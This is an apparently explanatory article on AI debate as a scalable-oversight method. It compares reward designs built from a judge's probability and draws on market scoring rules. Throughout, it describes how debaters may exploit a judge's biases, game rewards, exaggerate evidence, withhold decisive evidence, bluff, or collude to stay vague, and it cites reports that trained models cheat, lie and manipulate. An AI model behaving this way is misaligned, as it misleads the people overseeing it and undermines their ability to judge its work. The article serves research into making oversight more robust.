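# Paying AI debaters with a judge's probability: when honest argument is the best strategy

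## What does it mean to reward a debater with a judge's probability?

AI debate is a training method in which two AI systems argue over a question before a judge who knows less than they do. The judge, a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and reports a probability for each answer. Each debater can be rewarded with the probability the judge gives its answer, so that the higher the probability, the more strongly training reinforces the arguments that led to it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*, in the hope that the best way to win would be to tell the truth.

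### Supervising a model that knows more

Training needs a reward, and for some tasks a computer can supply one by checking a numerical answer to a mathematics problem or running a program's tests. Much of the work that people now want from AI systems cannot be checked this way. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a research project in the quantitative social sciences. The agent makes many choices, several of them defensible, and its instructions leave some rules unstated, such as not computing hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then analysing whichever looks most surprising. Even an expert would find the finished work very hard to judge directly. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes it as the problem of giving good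 feedback on work that we cannot do, or cannot check, ourselves.

Asking people to rate the work anyway is risky. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for turning a language model into an assistant, people score or rank a model's outputs, and training pushes the model toward whatever scores well. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the model may learn to sound truthful without being so. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) make a stronger claim in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, saying that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them.

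### The game proposed in 2018

Irving, Christiano and Amodei begin by sorting tasks by how much help a supervisor needs. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and can judge others on sight without being able to perform them, such as a backflip by a robot that is awkward to control. Harder tasks have flaws too subtle for the person to notice, so a second system has to point them out. But its criticism can also be flawed, and so can the reply to that criticism. In a debate, the systems keep responding to each other until they reach something the judge can settle.

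Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the transcript and picks a winner based only on what it contains. Each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The proposal illustrates this with a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. The judge leans toward Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge did not have either fact in mind at the start and only had to follow one line of objections to its end. A full comparison would also cover beaches, seasons and much else. The debate leaves these out on the assumption that a strong opponent would have steered toward any point that could change the result. After training, a user can skip the debate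 and take the opening answer to a question.

In this original version, the debaters choose their own answers, so both may defend the same one and neither has to lie. Many later experiments have instead assigned one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one. An argument that Irving and colleagues make about their own tests connects the two designs. If the debater with the correct answer beats every liar it meets, they argue, then honesty is the best strategy, and a debater trained to play optimally would become honest.

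### What the reward changes, and what it leaves alone

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used a reward of this kind to train debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. A language model writes two speeches for the same side of the same question. The debate continues from each speech, and the judge's final confidence in that side becomes the speech's reward. Training shifts the model toward the speech with the higher reward, and shifts it further when the gap between the two rewards is larger.

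Instructions do little to counter this pressure. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one model solved mathematics problems and a critic replied. The critic had instructions to confirm correct solutions, but its reward rose whenever the judge ruled against the solver. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved just like a critic instructed to attack.

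Researchers usually keep the judge fixed. Kenton and colleagues used a frozen, smaller Gemini model as the judge. Irving and colleagues also kept the judge fixed in an early experiment, in which debaters revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier. They explained that training the classifier together with the debaters would assume knowledge of the truth during the game, which debate is meant to avoid. However, Samuel Bowman's talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a project that alternated between improving the debaters and training the judge on questions with known answers.

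A fixed judge's weaknesses do not change, so long training gives the debaters time to find them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) warn in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that people rely on prior beliefs and biases that advanced systems may learn to exploit. Judge exploitation means raising the judge's probability through features of an argument that do not bear on the truth.

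### One debate, from question to reward

Arnesen and colleagues print a debate about why a family in a short story is travelling together. The debaters can read the story, but the judge sees only the passages they quote. Debater A argues that the family are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and quotes a character, Reba, who looks forward to a good-sized community and as many babies as the family likes. Debater B argues that they travel to make money, and quotes the grandfather, who boasts of a hundred million dollars that his relatives are waiting to inherit. A then dismisses the grandfather's remark as a personal grievance, and B replies that Reba is talking about having children, which doesn't show that the family are missionaries.

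A judge's credence in an answer is the probability the judge reports for it. Suppose the judge finishes with a credence of 0.7 in the missionary answer and 0.3 in the money answer. If each debater's reward is the judge's credence in its own answer, A earns 0.7 and B earns 0.3. Some designers prefer a scale centred on zero, which would give A a gain of 0.2 and B a loss of 0.2. Bowman describes rewards of this kind, in which a judge who is 75% confident in A gives A a small positive reward and B a small negative one. Moving the zero point doesn't change how either side should argue.

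If the reward had depended only on the judge's verdict, A would have received 1 and B would have received 0. Most of the judge's reaction would also have been lost, since a speech that raised the judge's credence from 0.55 to 0.7 would not have increased A's reward.

Researchers obtain the judge's probability in different ways. In Michael and colleagues' study, human judges entered it themselves. Arnesen and colleagues took it from the probabilities their judge model assigned to each debater's name. Kenton and colleagues asked their judge for eight verdicts and used each side's share of the votes, so six votes for the solver gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A share of votes measures how consistently the judge decides, which may differ from how sure it is. A judge that leaned only slightly toward one side, but did so on every reading, would cast all eight votes the same way.

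### Two readings of "probability on the correct answer"

That calculation did not depend on why the family was really travelling. This is easy to miss because "probability on the correct answer" can describe two different rewards. The first is the judge's probability on the answer the debater claims is correct. The second is the judge's probability on the answer that really is correct, whichever side the debater argued. Only the second requires an answer key. We will call the first the linear payoff and the second the accuracy payoff.

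Suppose the answer key shows that the family was travelling to make money. Under the linear payoff, A still receives 0.7 for defending a false answer, and B still receives 0.3 for defending the true one. Under the accuracy payoff, both receive 0.3, because that is the probability the judge gave to the true answer. A would have received more by arguing badly. The debaters no longer compete under this payoff, since both receive more when the judge gives the true answer a higher probability.

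Michael and colleagues used both ideas in one experiment. The judge's score depended on the probability the judge gave to the correct answer, which the experimenters knew, while each debater's score depended on the probability the judge gave to that debater's own answer. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure results, not to train their debaters. But in a side experiment they rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, and the critic improved slowly.

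They leave the key out because a developer who had correct answers for training could reward the model for giving them and would not need a judge. Debate is meant for questions that have no key, and for those a developer can compute the reward only under the first reading of the phrase. This is why the linear payoff gets most of the attention.

### Four terms

With the linear payoff, debate is a constant-sum game because the two debaters' rewards always add up to 1, whether the split is 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.9 and 0.1. One debater can gain only what the other loses, so they gain nothing by cooperating.

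An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. In the 2018 version of the game, each debater may defend the true answer or a false one. Suppose the judge gives an honest debater 0.8 against a liar, and gives each debater 0.5 when both are honest or both are lying. If both are honest, either would fall from 0.5 to 0.2 by switching to a lie. If both are lying, either would rise from 0.5 to 0.8 by switching to the truth. Honesty on both sides is therefore the only equilibrium. If the judge instead gave an honest debater 0.4 against a liar, the liar would earn 0.6, and lying on both sides would be the only equilibrium.

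A judge is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the answers are right. A judge who reports 0.7 for the favoured answer on a hundred questions is calibrated at that level if about seventy of those answers are right, and overconfident if only fifty-five are. Even a calibrated judge will favour the wrong answer in about three out of ten such cases, and the travelling family's question could be one of them.

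A proper scoring rule scores a stated probability so that forecasters expect the best score when they state their true belief. Michael and colleagues scored their judges by the base-2 logarithm of the probability placed on the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Ignoring that penalty, a judge who believes an answer is 70% likely expects a score of about −0.88 from reporting 0.7, −1.10 from exaggerating to 0.9, and −1.00 from retreating to 0.5, so the honest report is best. Scoring the judge by the raw probability on the correct answer would not be proper, because the same judge would expect 0.58 from reporting 0.7 but 0.70 from reporting complete certainty. Either rule affects the incentives of whoever states the probability, which in debate is the judge.

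### The argument for honesty, step by step

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that, in debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. A protocol is incentive-compatible if honesty is each participant's best strategy. The argument that debate has this property is as follows.

1. When a debater defends a false answer, its opponent can find a flaw and explain it in terms the judge can follow.
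2. The judge recognises a sound refutation and shifts credence away from the refuted answer.
3. Arguing for the true answer therefore earns more, on average, than arguing for a false one.
4. Training moves debaters toward whatever earns more, so trained debaters argue for the truth.

How easily an opponent can find the flaw in a false argument depends on how the argument is built. Li and colleagues imagine a debater who must show that most published papers in a field support some statistical assumption, and who claims that two thirds of them do. If no majority supports it, the debater has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. An opponent who checks a random paper from those cited as support then has at least a one in four chance of exposing a lie, and a handful of checks will probably be enough. If the debater had claimed support from 50 papers out of 99, the claim could be false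 because of a single misdescribed paper, and the opponent might have to read all 50 to find it.

The judge's part is harder than it looks, because the judge must recognise sound refutations without being persuaded by unsound ones. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic's replies grew much longer. The judge favoured longer replies, and the critic was soon winning on almost every problem.

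Training may also fail to reach an honest equilibrium. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) sets out what a developer would have to defend to call a debate-trained system safe. It lists the claim that training has reached an approximate equilibrium separately from the claim that the system rarely makes mistakes at that equilibrium, and also includes the assumption that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough. Irving and colleagues had already described one way training could miss an honest equilibrium, in which the debaters learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose to the next lie they face.

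## Which rewards can be built from the judge's probability, and how do they differ?

In the debate about the travelling family, the linear payoff gave Debater A 0.7. A designer could instead have given A the logarithm of 0.7, or a flat 1 for winning the verdict. None of these rewards falls as the judge's probability for A rises. But they differ in how much a given increase in that probability adds to A's reward, and in whether one debater's gain is always the other's loss.

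### Four payoffs on the debater's own answer

Let p be the judge's final credence in a debater's own answer. With two answers in play, the judge's credence in the opponent's answer is 1 − p. There are four main ways to turn p into a reward:

- The verdict payoff is 1 if p is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Irving and colleagues used it in their digit experiment, where the win went to the debater whose label had the higher score from the classifier.
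- The linear payoff is p itself.
- The log payoff is the natural logarithm of p, written ln p. It is 0 when the judge is certain of the debater's answer, and it falls without limit as p approaches 0. Michael and colleagues scored their human debaters this way, using logarithms to base 2.
- The log-odds payoff is ln(p/(1 − p)). A credence of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, and ln 9 is about 2.2. This payoff is positive above 0.5 and negative below it, with no limit in either direction.

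| Credence p | Verdict | Linear | Log | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | −0.51 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | −0.11 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | −0.01 | 4.60 |

A payoff's marginal reward is the rate at which it rises as p rises. The verdict payoff is flat except for its jump at 0.5, so its marginal reward is zero everywhere else. The marginal rewards for the other three are as follows.

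| Credence p | Linear: 1 | Log: 1/p | Log-odds: 1/(p(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1.67 | 4.17 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.11 | 11.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.01 | 101 |

Under the log payoff, a debater who is losing gains the most from a small shift in the judge's probability. The marginal reward is 10 when the judge gives the debater's side a probability of 0.1, and 1.11 at 0.9. Under the log-odds payoff, the losing and winning debaters gain equally from a small shift. The marginal reward is 11.1 at both 0.1 and 0.9, and is lowest when the judge is undecided.

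### When the shape matters

If a debater knows exactly what credence each of two speeches would produce, it does better by choosing the one with the higher credence, whether the reward is linear, log or log-odds. The shape of the reward starts to matter when the debater is unsure how the judge will react.

Suppose a debater is losing, and the judge gives its side a probability of 0.3. The debater can make a sound point that would raise the probability to 0.45, or it can bluff, which would raise it to 0.55 one time in ten and lower it to 0.1 the rest of the time. Under the verdict payoff, the sound point earns nothing because the debater still loses, while the bluff earns 0.1 on average. Under the linear payoff, the sound point earns 0.45 and the bluff averages only 0.145. The log and log-odds payoffs also favour the sound point. So of these payoffs, only the verdict payoff gives a debater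 with a weak case this reason to gamble.

Unlike the linear and log payoffs, the log-odds payoff encourages a debater who is ahead to gamble. Suppose the judge's probability is 0.9, and the debater can either stop or add a claim that is equally likely to move it to 0.99 or 0.81. Adding the claim leaves the average linear payoff at 0.9, lowers the average log payoff from −0.105 to −0.110, and raises the average log-odds payoff from 2.20 to 3.02.

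All of this assumes that the judge's credence determines its verdict. If the judge instead picked a winner at random, choosing each side with probability equal to its credence in that side, a debater given credence p would win with probability p. Its expected verdict payoff would then equal its linear payoff. Averaging several verdicts, as Kenton and colleagues did, brings the reward closer to that expected value.

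The shape of the payoff also affects which comparisons influence training most, even when nothing is uncertain, if the training method makes larger updates for larger differences in reward. Under the linear payoff, raising the judge's credence from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth the same as raising it from 0.7 to 0.8. Under the log payoff, the first increase is worth about five times as much because it doubles the credence.

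### Do the debaters still have opposed interests?

Like the linear payoffs, the two debaters' log-odds payoffs have a fixed total, which is 0 because swapping p and 1 − p only changes the payoff's sign. The verdict payoffs add up to 1 unless the judge ends at exactly 0.5, when neither debater wins. A designer can remove that exception by giving each debater half a point for a tie.

If one debater receives log p and the other log(1 − p), their total payoff depends on p and is highest when p is 0.5. With base-2 logs, the total is −2 bits at 0.5, about −2.06 at 0.6, −3.47 at 0.9 and −6.66 at 0.99. When a debate moves the judge from 0.5 to 0.9, the winner gains 0.85 bits and the loser loses 2.32, so their total is lower than if the judge had stayed undecided.

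Each debater still wants the judge to have a higher credence in its own answer, but both now want to avoid decisive evidence when they can't predict which side it will favour. For example, a passage in the story might move the judge from 0.5 to 0.9 in favour of one side, with neither debater able to tell which. Each debater expects −1.74 bits on average if either quotes the passage, and receives −1 bit if neither does, so both have a reason to leave it out even though it would inform the judge. Under the linear payoff, each expects 0.5 whether or not the passage comes up, so neither has a reason to hide it.

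This shared interest can easily break down in a single debate, because a debater who knows that the passage supports its own side raises its payoff from −1 to −0.15 bits by quoting it. The opponent's resulting loss does not deter it.

Under log payoffs, repeating the debate can change the best strategy. Irving and colleagues argued that using information from past debates would not change optimal play, because the game is zero-sum and a debater can do no better than treat each debate separately. That reasoning does not carry over to log payoffs. Suppose that in every debate one debater, chosen at random, holds a passage of this kind and knows which side it favours. Each debater averages −1.74 bits per debate if the holder always discloses the passage, and receives −1 if the holder never does. A debater who discloses after both have been keeping quiet gains 0.85 bits once. If its opponent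 responds by always disclosing from then on, the debater loses an average of 0.74 bits in each later debate, so two more debates would wipe out the gain. An agreement to stay vague could therefore hold, provided the debaters remember earlier debates and expect to meet again. This calculation covers only incentives, and trained debaters might never find such an arrangement.

The log payoff becomes competitive again if each debater receives its own log payoff minus its opponent's. The result is ln p − ln(1 − p), the log-odds payoff. But this makes rewards very large near certainty. Moving the judge's probability from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 2.30 to the reward, slightly more than moving it from 0.5 to 0.9. If a judge's probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, most of the reward can depend on differences that mean very little.

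### Training debaters on a calibrated judge

Arnesen and colleagues began with a judge of that kind, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. They wanted to train debaters on the judge's confidence, but it gave overconfident probabilities when prompted for them. It also tended to agree with whoever was speaking. In consultancy, a baseline in which one adviser argues for an answer unopposed, it sided with the adviser 72% of the time, although the adviser was arguing for the correct answer only half the time.

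They therefore fine-tuned the judge on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from earlier studies. The training labels were human judges' verdicts and stated confidence rather than the correct answers, so the judge learned to imitate human judgement, including its mistakes. Roughly one verdict in ten may have been wrong.

The fine-tuned judge wrote out a winner and a percentage for its confidence, but the probabilities it assigned to the two debaters' names were better calibrated. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Before fine-tuning, the probabilities on the names clustered near 0 and 1, but afterwards they did not.

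The debaters argued over difficult questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories. One defended the correct answer, and the other the wrong answer that human annotators had found most tempting. The judge could see which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Each debater wrote an opening speech without seeing its opponent's, then a second speech after reading both openings.

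The debater was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta. The researchers first fine-tuned it to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4 Turbo, then trained it with a modified form of direct preference optimisation. The usual form of this method takes two responses to the same prompt, one labelled as better, and makes the model more likely to produce the better one. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. The labels record which response is better but not by how much.

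The modified form also takes account of the size of the difference. If two speeches have rewards r₀ and r₁, the training target for preferring the first is

1 / (1 + e^(−γ(r₀ − r₁))),

where γ sets how strongly a difference in reward counts. They chose γ = 7 for debate. With the linear payoff, a speech that leads to a confidence of 0.7 has a target of about 59% against one that leads to 0.65, and about 74% against one that leads to 0.55. The usual method would treat the first speech as simply better in both cases.

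In each debate, the same debater produced two openings, each followed by two possible second speeches. This gave four complete transcripts and three pairs for comparison. The reward for an opening was the judge's average confidence over the two transcripts that contained it. Each of two rounds of data collection added 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions.

The researchers tested the debater and judge on 433 questions. The debater's win rate against other versions saved during training rose from 31% before preference training to 67% afterwards. The judge also became 4 percentage points more accurate when the fully trained model debated a copy of itself, although the researchers had not rewarded the debaters for accuracy or trained the judge on the debaters' speeches. Accuracy rose on both easier and harder questions.

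Consultancy training showed no such trend. The judge agreed with the untrained adviser 36% of the time and with the fully trained one about half the time, but it was no better at telling correct from incorrect advice.

Most of debate's advantage over consultancy appears to come from the judge hearing both sides. Averaged over all the saved versions, the judge was right 77% of the time in debate and 68% in ordinary consultancy. Combining the judge's separate assessments of an adviser for each answer raised consultancy's accuracy to 72%. Showing the judge both advisers' speeches together raised it to 75%, although neither adviser had seen the other's arguments. The judge was also as accurate after one-turn debates, which left no chance to reply, as after two-turn debates.

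Arnesen and colleagues conclude that refutation did little to change the judge's decisions. The argument for honesty depends on one debater exposing the flaws in the other's case, so this finding weakens the experiment's support for that argument. The experiment shows that training on the linear payoff can make debates more informative, but not that refutation is the cause.

Another possible cause is the debaters' behaviour. After training, debaters quoted 96% more words and advisers quoted 70% fewer, though the advisers' trend was barely significant. The researchers also tested the speeches on GPT-4o, which they had not trained as a judge. Win rates with GPT-4o and with the original judge had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for advisers, which suggests that some of what the advisers had learned worked only on the judge that trained them.

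### Linear, log and log-odds rewards compared

In the same study, Arnesen and colleagues compared the judge's confidence, its logarithm and its log-odds as rewards, running one round of preference training with each. They also trained a model in the usual way, with only a label for the better speech. They adjusted γ to give preferred speeches the same total weight under all three rewards, so the rewards differed mainly in which comparisons counted most.

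All three beat both the starting model and the usual method. The linear reward did best, by a small margin.

| Reward in training | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against the usual method | Win rate against the linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 79% | 67% | 41% |
| Log-odds | 76% | 71% | 42% |

The researchers had reason to expect more from the log-odds reward because its training target has a natural meaning when γ = 1. The target is the probability that the first speech would win and the second would lose, given that exactly one of them wins. However, their example of how this reward differs from the linear reward mistakenly treats a comparison of 0.9 with 0.1 as equivalent to one of 0.99 with 0.9. The differences in log-odds are 4.39 and 2.40.

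The result was a practical reason to use the judge's raw confidence in the main experiment, but it has several limits as a test of the payoffs themselves. One is that two models debated each question twice, swapping sides, and the winner was the model whose average judge confidence was above 50%. That model also had the higher total linear payoff, so the test favoured the model trained to maximise that payoff.

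The experiment was also a weak test of the log payoff's most distinctive property, which is that it may make debaters avoid decisive evidence. The researchers averaged the judge's confidence over the different continuations of an opening speech before taking the logarithm, so an opening that led to 0.9 in one continuation and 0.1 in the other received the same reward as one that led to 0.5 in both. If they had applied the log payoff to each finished debate instead, the second opening would have scored higher.

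It also did not test the verdict payoff. In the usual form of preference training, a speech that leads to a judge's probability of 0.9 counts as better than one that leads to 0.6. Under the verdict payoff they would tie, because both speeches win.

A higher win rate does not show that a model is more honest. The published comparison of the three rewards uses win rates from debates in which the experimenters assigned each debater its answer. A model with a 59% win rate over another may have found better evidence for true answers, become better at defending false ones, or both. A more direct test would let each model choose which answer to defend. Arnesen and colleagues did this with the model before preference training, to sort questions by difficulty, and it chose the correct answer 66% of the time.

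In experiments by Arcadia Alignment, a research group, one model proposed a solution to a problem and a weaker model judged how likely it was to be correct. The researchers sampled many solutions and selected the ones the judge scored highest, a method called best-of-n, without retraining the proposer. On ten programming questions, stronger selection made the proposer win more often but its solutions less accurate. The effect disappeared when another model criticised the solution before the judge scored it.

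Later work has mostly taken the linear payoff as given. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues and Arcadia Alignment both used it without setting out to compare it with log or log-odds payoffs. Arcadia Alignment preferred the judge's token probability to repeated verdicts because, with five verdicts per solution, many solutions might have tied at five out of five.

Best-of-n would also be a weak test of payoff shape, because it depends only on how the options rank, and the linear, log and log-odds payoffs all rank known outcomes in the same order. A critic who speaks last would therefore pick the same criticism under any of them. Only the proposer's choices could differ between payoffs, because its score for each solution is an average over several possible criticisms.

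## Whom does a proper scoring rule make honest?

The log payoff has the same formula as a well-known proper scoring rule, but that doesn't give a debater who receives it a reason to be honest. A proper rule rewards honesty only in whoever states the probability, and in a debate the judge states it.

### Two proper rules and an improper one

Suppose a forecaster believes an answer is right with probability q, and reports r. The log score is ln r if the answer turns out to be right and ln(1 − r) if it turns out to be wrong, so the forecaster expects

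q ln r + (1 − q) ln(1 − r).

The slope of this expression is (q − r)/(r(1 − r)), which is positive when r is below q and negative when r is above it. The expected score therefore has a single peak, at r = q.

The Brier score is the squared error of the forecast, with a minus sign here so that higher is better. It is −(1 − r)² if the answer is right and −r² if it is wrong. The expected score works out as

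−(r − q)² − q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when r = q. So this rule is proper too.

Now suppose the score is the raw probability the forecaster gave to the true outcome, which is r if the answer is right and 1 − r if it is wrong. The expected score is (1 − q) + (2q − 1)r. If q is above 0.5, this increases with r, so a forecaster who is 51% sure does best by reporting r = 1, or certainty.

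Proper rules share the same best report but differ in how sharply they penalise other reports, which can affect training. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained an open language model on 7,076 questions about news events, separately with each of five proper rules. Before training, the average gap between the model's stated probabilities and the observed frequencies was 0.110. It fell to 0.043 with the log score and 0.057 with the Brier score, but only to 0.095 with a rule that puts most of its weight on forecasts near 0.5. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

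### Reporters and persuaders

A scoring rule has two inputs, a stated probability and an outcome. The forecaster chooses the first without knowing the second.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model in this position in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The model gave an answer and its confidence in it, and received 1 point if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong, minus the squared error of the confidence. On questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained only on correctness. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62% and 63%.

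Even for a reporter, a proper scoring rule encourages honesty only about the stated confidence. Damani and colleagues point out that replacing the squared error in the reward with the log score could favour wrong answers. Suppose the model's best answer has an even chance of being right. If it gives that answer and honestly reports 0.5, it earns an average of 0.5 for correctness minus a log penalty of 0.69, or −0.19. If it instead gives an answer it knows is wrong and reports zero confidence, which is also honest, it earns 0. The squared-error (Brier) version avoids this because, with honest confidence, an answer with probability q of being right earns q² on average, so likelier answers earn more.

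In a debate, the judge is the one who reports a probability. Scoring human judges with a log rule, as Michael and colleagues did, gives them a reason to report their true credence. It does not make that credence correct, since a judge who believes a misleading speech will honestly report a mistaken belief.

The debaters are rewarded for persuading the judge. A debater's payoff is calculated only from p, the judge's credence in its answer, and not from whether that answer is correct. Under the log payoff, a debater expects ln p whether it thinks its answer is 90% or 10% likely to be right, so in both cases it wants p to be as high as possible.

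Some experiments study the persuader's role on its own. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) uses a prompt that gives a language model the role of a prosecutor and instructs it to reveal evidence strategically to maximise the probability of conviction. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes training a model with a reward based on how much it gains by persuading another model. A persuader may still tell the truth if lies fail to persuade, but the propriety of the scoring rule is not the reason they fail.

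### Paying debaters for the judge's accuracy

A designer with an answer key can make a debater's beliefs matter again by giving both debaters the log score of the judge's final credence. A debater who believes an answer is right with probability q then expects q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), where p is the judge's final credence in that answer. This is the forecaster's expression with the judge's credence in place of the report, so the debater wants the judge to finish at q. If the accuracy payoff used the raw probability instead of its log, the same debater would want the judge to be certain of whichever answer it thought more likely.

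In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) used a reward of this kind to train a single writer. A language model wrote a passage, and a reader used it to forecast the answer to a related question. The writer's reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer. The trained model was much better calibrated than models tuned for factual accuracy, and about as accurate.

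Band and colleagues call a writer calibrated, relative to a particular reader, if its text leads that reader to make calibrated forecasts. This definition does not require the claims in the text to be accurate, and with some readers accurate claims are not the best way to produce such forecasts.

Suppose a judge starts at even odds, and a debater has evidence that is four times as likely to appear if an answer is right as if it is wrong. Multiplying the starting odds by this likelihood ratio gives odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8, which is what the debater believes. But this judge under-reacts to evidence and takes the square root of every likelihood ratio. If the debater honestly reports a ratio of 4 to 1, the judge treats it as 2 to 1 and reaches a probability of only 0.67. To bring the judge to 0.8, the debater has to report a ratio of 16 to 1.

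| Strength claimed | Judge's credence | Debater's expected log score | Credence of a reader who takes the claim at face value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 (honest) | 0.67 | −0.544 | 0.80 |
| 16 to 1 | 0.80 | −0.500 | 0.94 |
| 64 to 1 | 0.89 | −0.534 | 0.98 |

Even a claim of 64 to 1, which moves the judge past the debater's own belief of 0.8, earns a higher expected score than the honest claim. The Brier score would also favour 16 to 1, because the debater's expected score under any proper rule is highest when the judge ends at 0.8.

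The square-root judge is a special case of a model by the economist David Grether, in which people raise the likelihood ratio and the prior odds to powers that may differ from 1. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) describes simulated listeners of this kind with parameters between 0.5 and 1.5. A judge who raised likelihood ratios to the power 1.5 would treat 4 to 1 as 8 to 1, so a debater would do best to understate the evidence as about 2.5 to 1.

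Even if false claims were forbidden, the debater could gain by hiding relevant evidence. Suppose the ratio of 4 to 1 combines a passage that favours the answer by 8 to 1 with one that counts against it by 2 to 1. If the debater quotes both, the square-root judge reaches only 0.67. If it quotes only the favourable one, the judge reaches 0.74, which is closer to 0.8, so the debater does better.

The debaters no longer compete under this payoff, so an opponent who also believes 0.8 would lower its own reward by exposing the exaggeration.

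If only the judge's final number matters, the exaggeration does some good, since 0.8 is a better estimate than 0.67. It becomes a problem when someone else relies on the transcript, or when the developer replaces the judge with one who takes evidence at face value. A debater trained to claim 16 to 1 would lead the new judge to a probability of 0.94.

### Paying for each improvement

When both debaters receive the judge's final score, each also benefits from the other's contributions. A designer can instead pay each debater for how much it changes the score. The judge reports a credence after every speech, and once the answer is known, the speaker receives the score of the credence after its speech minus the score of the one before it.

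The idea comes from prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the market price serves as a probability. Robin Hanson proposed market scoring rules in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003). Anyone may replace the current probability with a new one, and they then receive the score of the new report and pay the score of the previous one. Suppose one trader moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.6, and a second then moves it from 0.6 to 0.8. With natural logs, the first trader gains 0.18 if the event happens and loses 0.22 if it does not, while the second gains 0.29 or loses 0.69.

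The intermediate scores cancel when the payments are added together. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that the sponsor's total cost therefore depends only on the first and last reports, however many people take part. In a yes-or-no market that opens at 0.5, the log rule costs the sponsor at most ln 2, about 0.69.

A trader that reports only once cannot change the previous score, so its best report is its true belief. A trader that reports repeatedly may do better by misreporting, because an early report can influence what others do before its next turn. Hanson's 2003 analysis sets this possibility aside in a note.

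In *Gaming Prediction Markets*, Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010) studied a market in which Alice reports, then Bob, then Alice again. They found that whether the traders report honestly depends on how their information is related. In one of their examples, a batch of products is made from either good or poor materials. A product breaks in its first month 1% of the time if the materials are good and 10% of the time if they are poor, and each buyer knows only whether their own broke. Once the quality of the materials is known, one buyer's experience carries no information about another's. In such cases the market has only one equilibrium, in which everyone reveals what they know at the first opportunity.

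The reason is that a second piece of evidence of this kind adds less than the first. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a test result that is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. From a starting probability of 0.5, the first report improves the log score by 0.28 bits on average and the second by only 0.18, so each prefers to report first.

Other evidence becomes more valuable in combination. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) gives an example that amounts to this: two traders each see one of two coins, and the question is whether the coins show the same face. Seeing one coin leaves the probability at 0.5, but seeing both settles the question, an improvement of 1 bit. In a debate, where speakers can describe their coins, whoever did so second would earn the whole bit. If Alice had the first and last turns, she would do best to keep quiet until Bob had described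 his coin.

Chen and Waggoner call the two kinds of information substitutes and complements. They prove that under strict versions of these conditions, traders with substitutes always reveal their information as early as possible, and traders with complements hold it back as long as possible. They also show that a designer cannot always turn complements into substitutes by choosing a different scoring rule.

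Gao, Zhang and Chen, in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, found that traders also compete to delay when their signals are independent of each other but jointly bear on the outcome, as votes in an election do. They also cite a laboratory experiment by Jian and Sami, in which participants behaved largely as the theory predicts when the order of trading was fixed and known in advance, as it usually is in a debate.

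Bluffing is a risk as well as delay. Chen and colleagues show that when signals are independent in this way, Alice can gain by making a report that contradicts her information, letting Bob build on it, and then correcting the result. If Bob did nothing in between, the correction would only win back what she lost by bluffing. She gains because Bob's mistake leaves her more to improve.

Debates are likely to contain both substitutes, such as two quotations that support the same fact, and complements, such as two premises that prove nothing separately. If a debater saves a crucial premise for the last speech, the opponent has no chance to challenge it. As a partial remedy for markets, Chen and colleagues propose making later improvements count for less. In their model of a market that continues indefinitely, the probability then approaches what it would be if everyone had shared their information.

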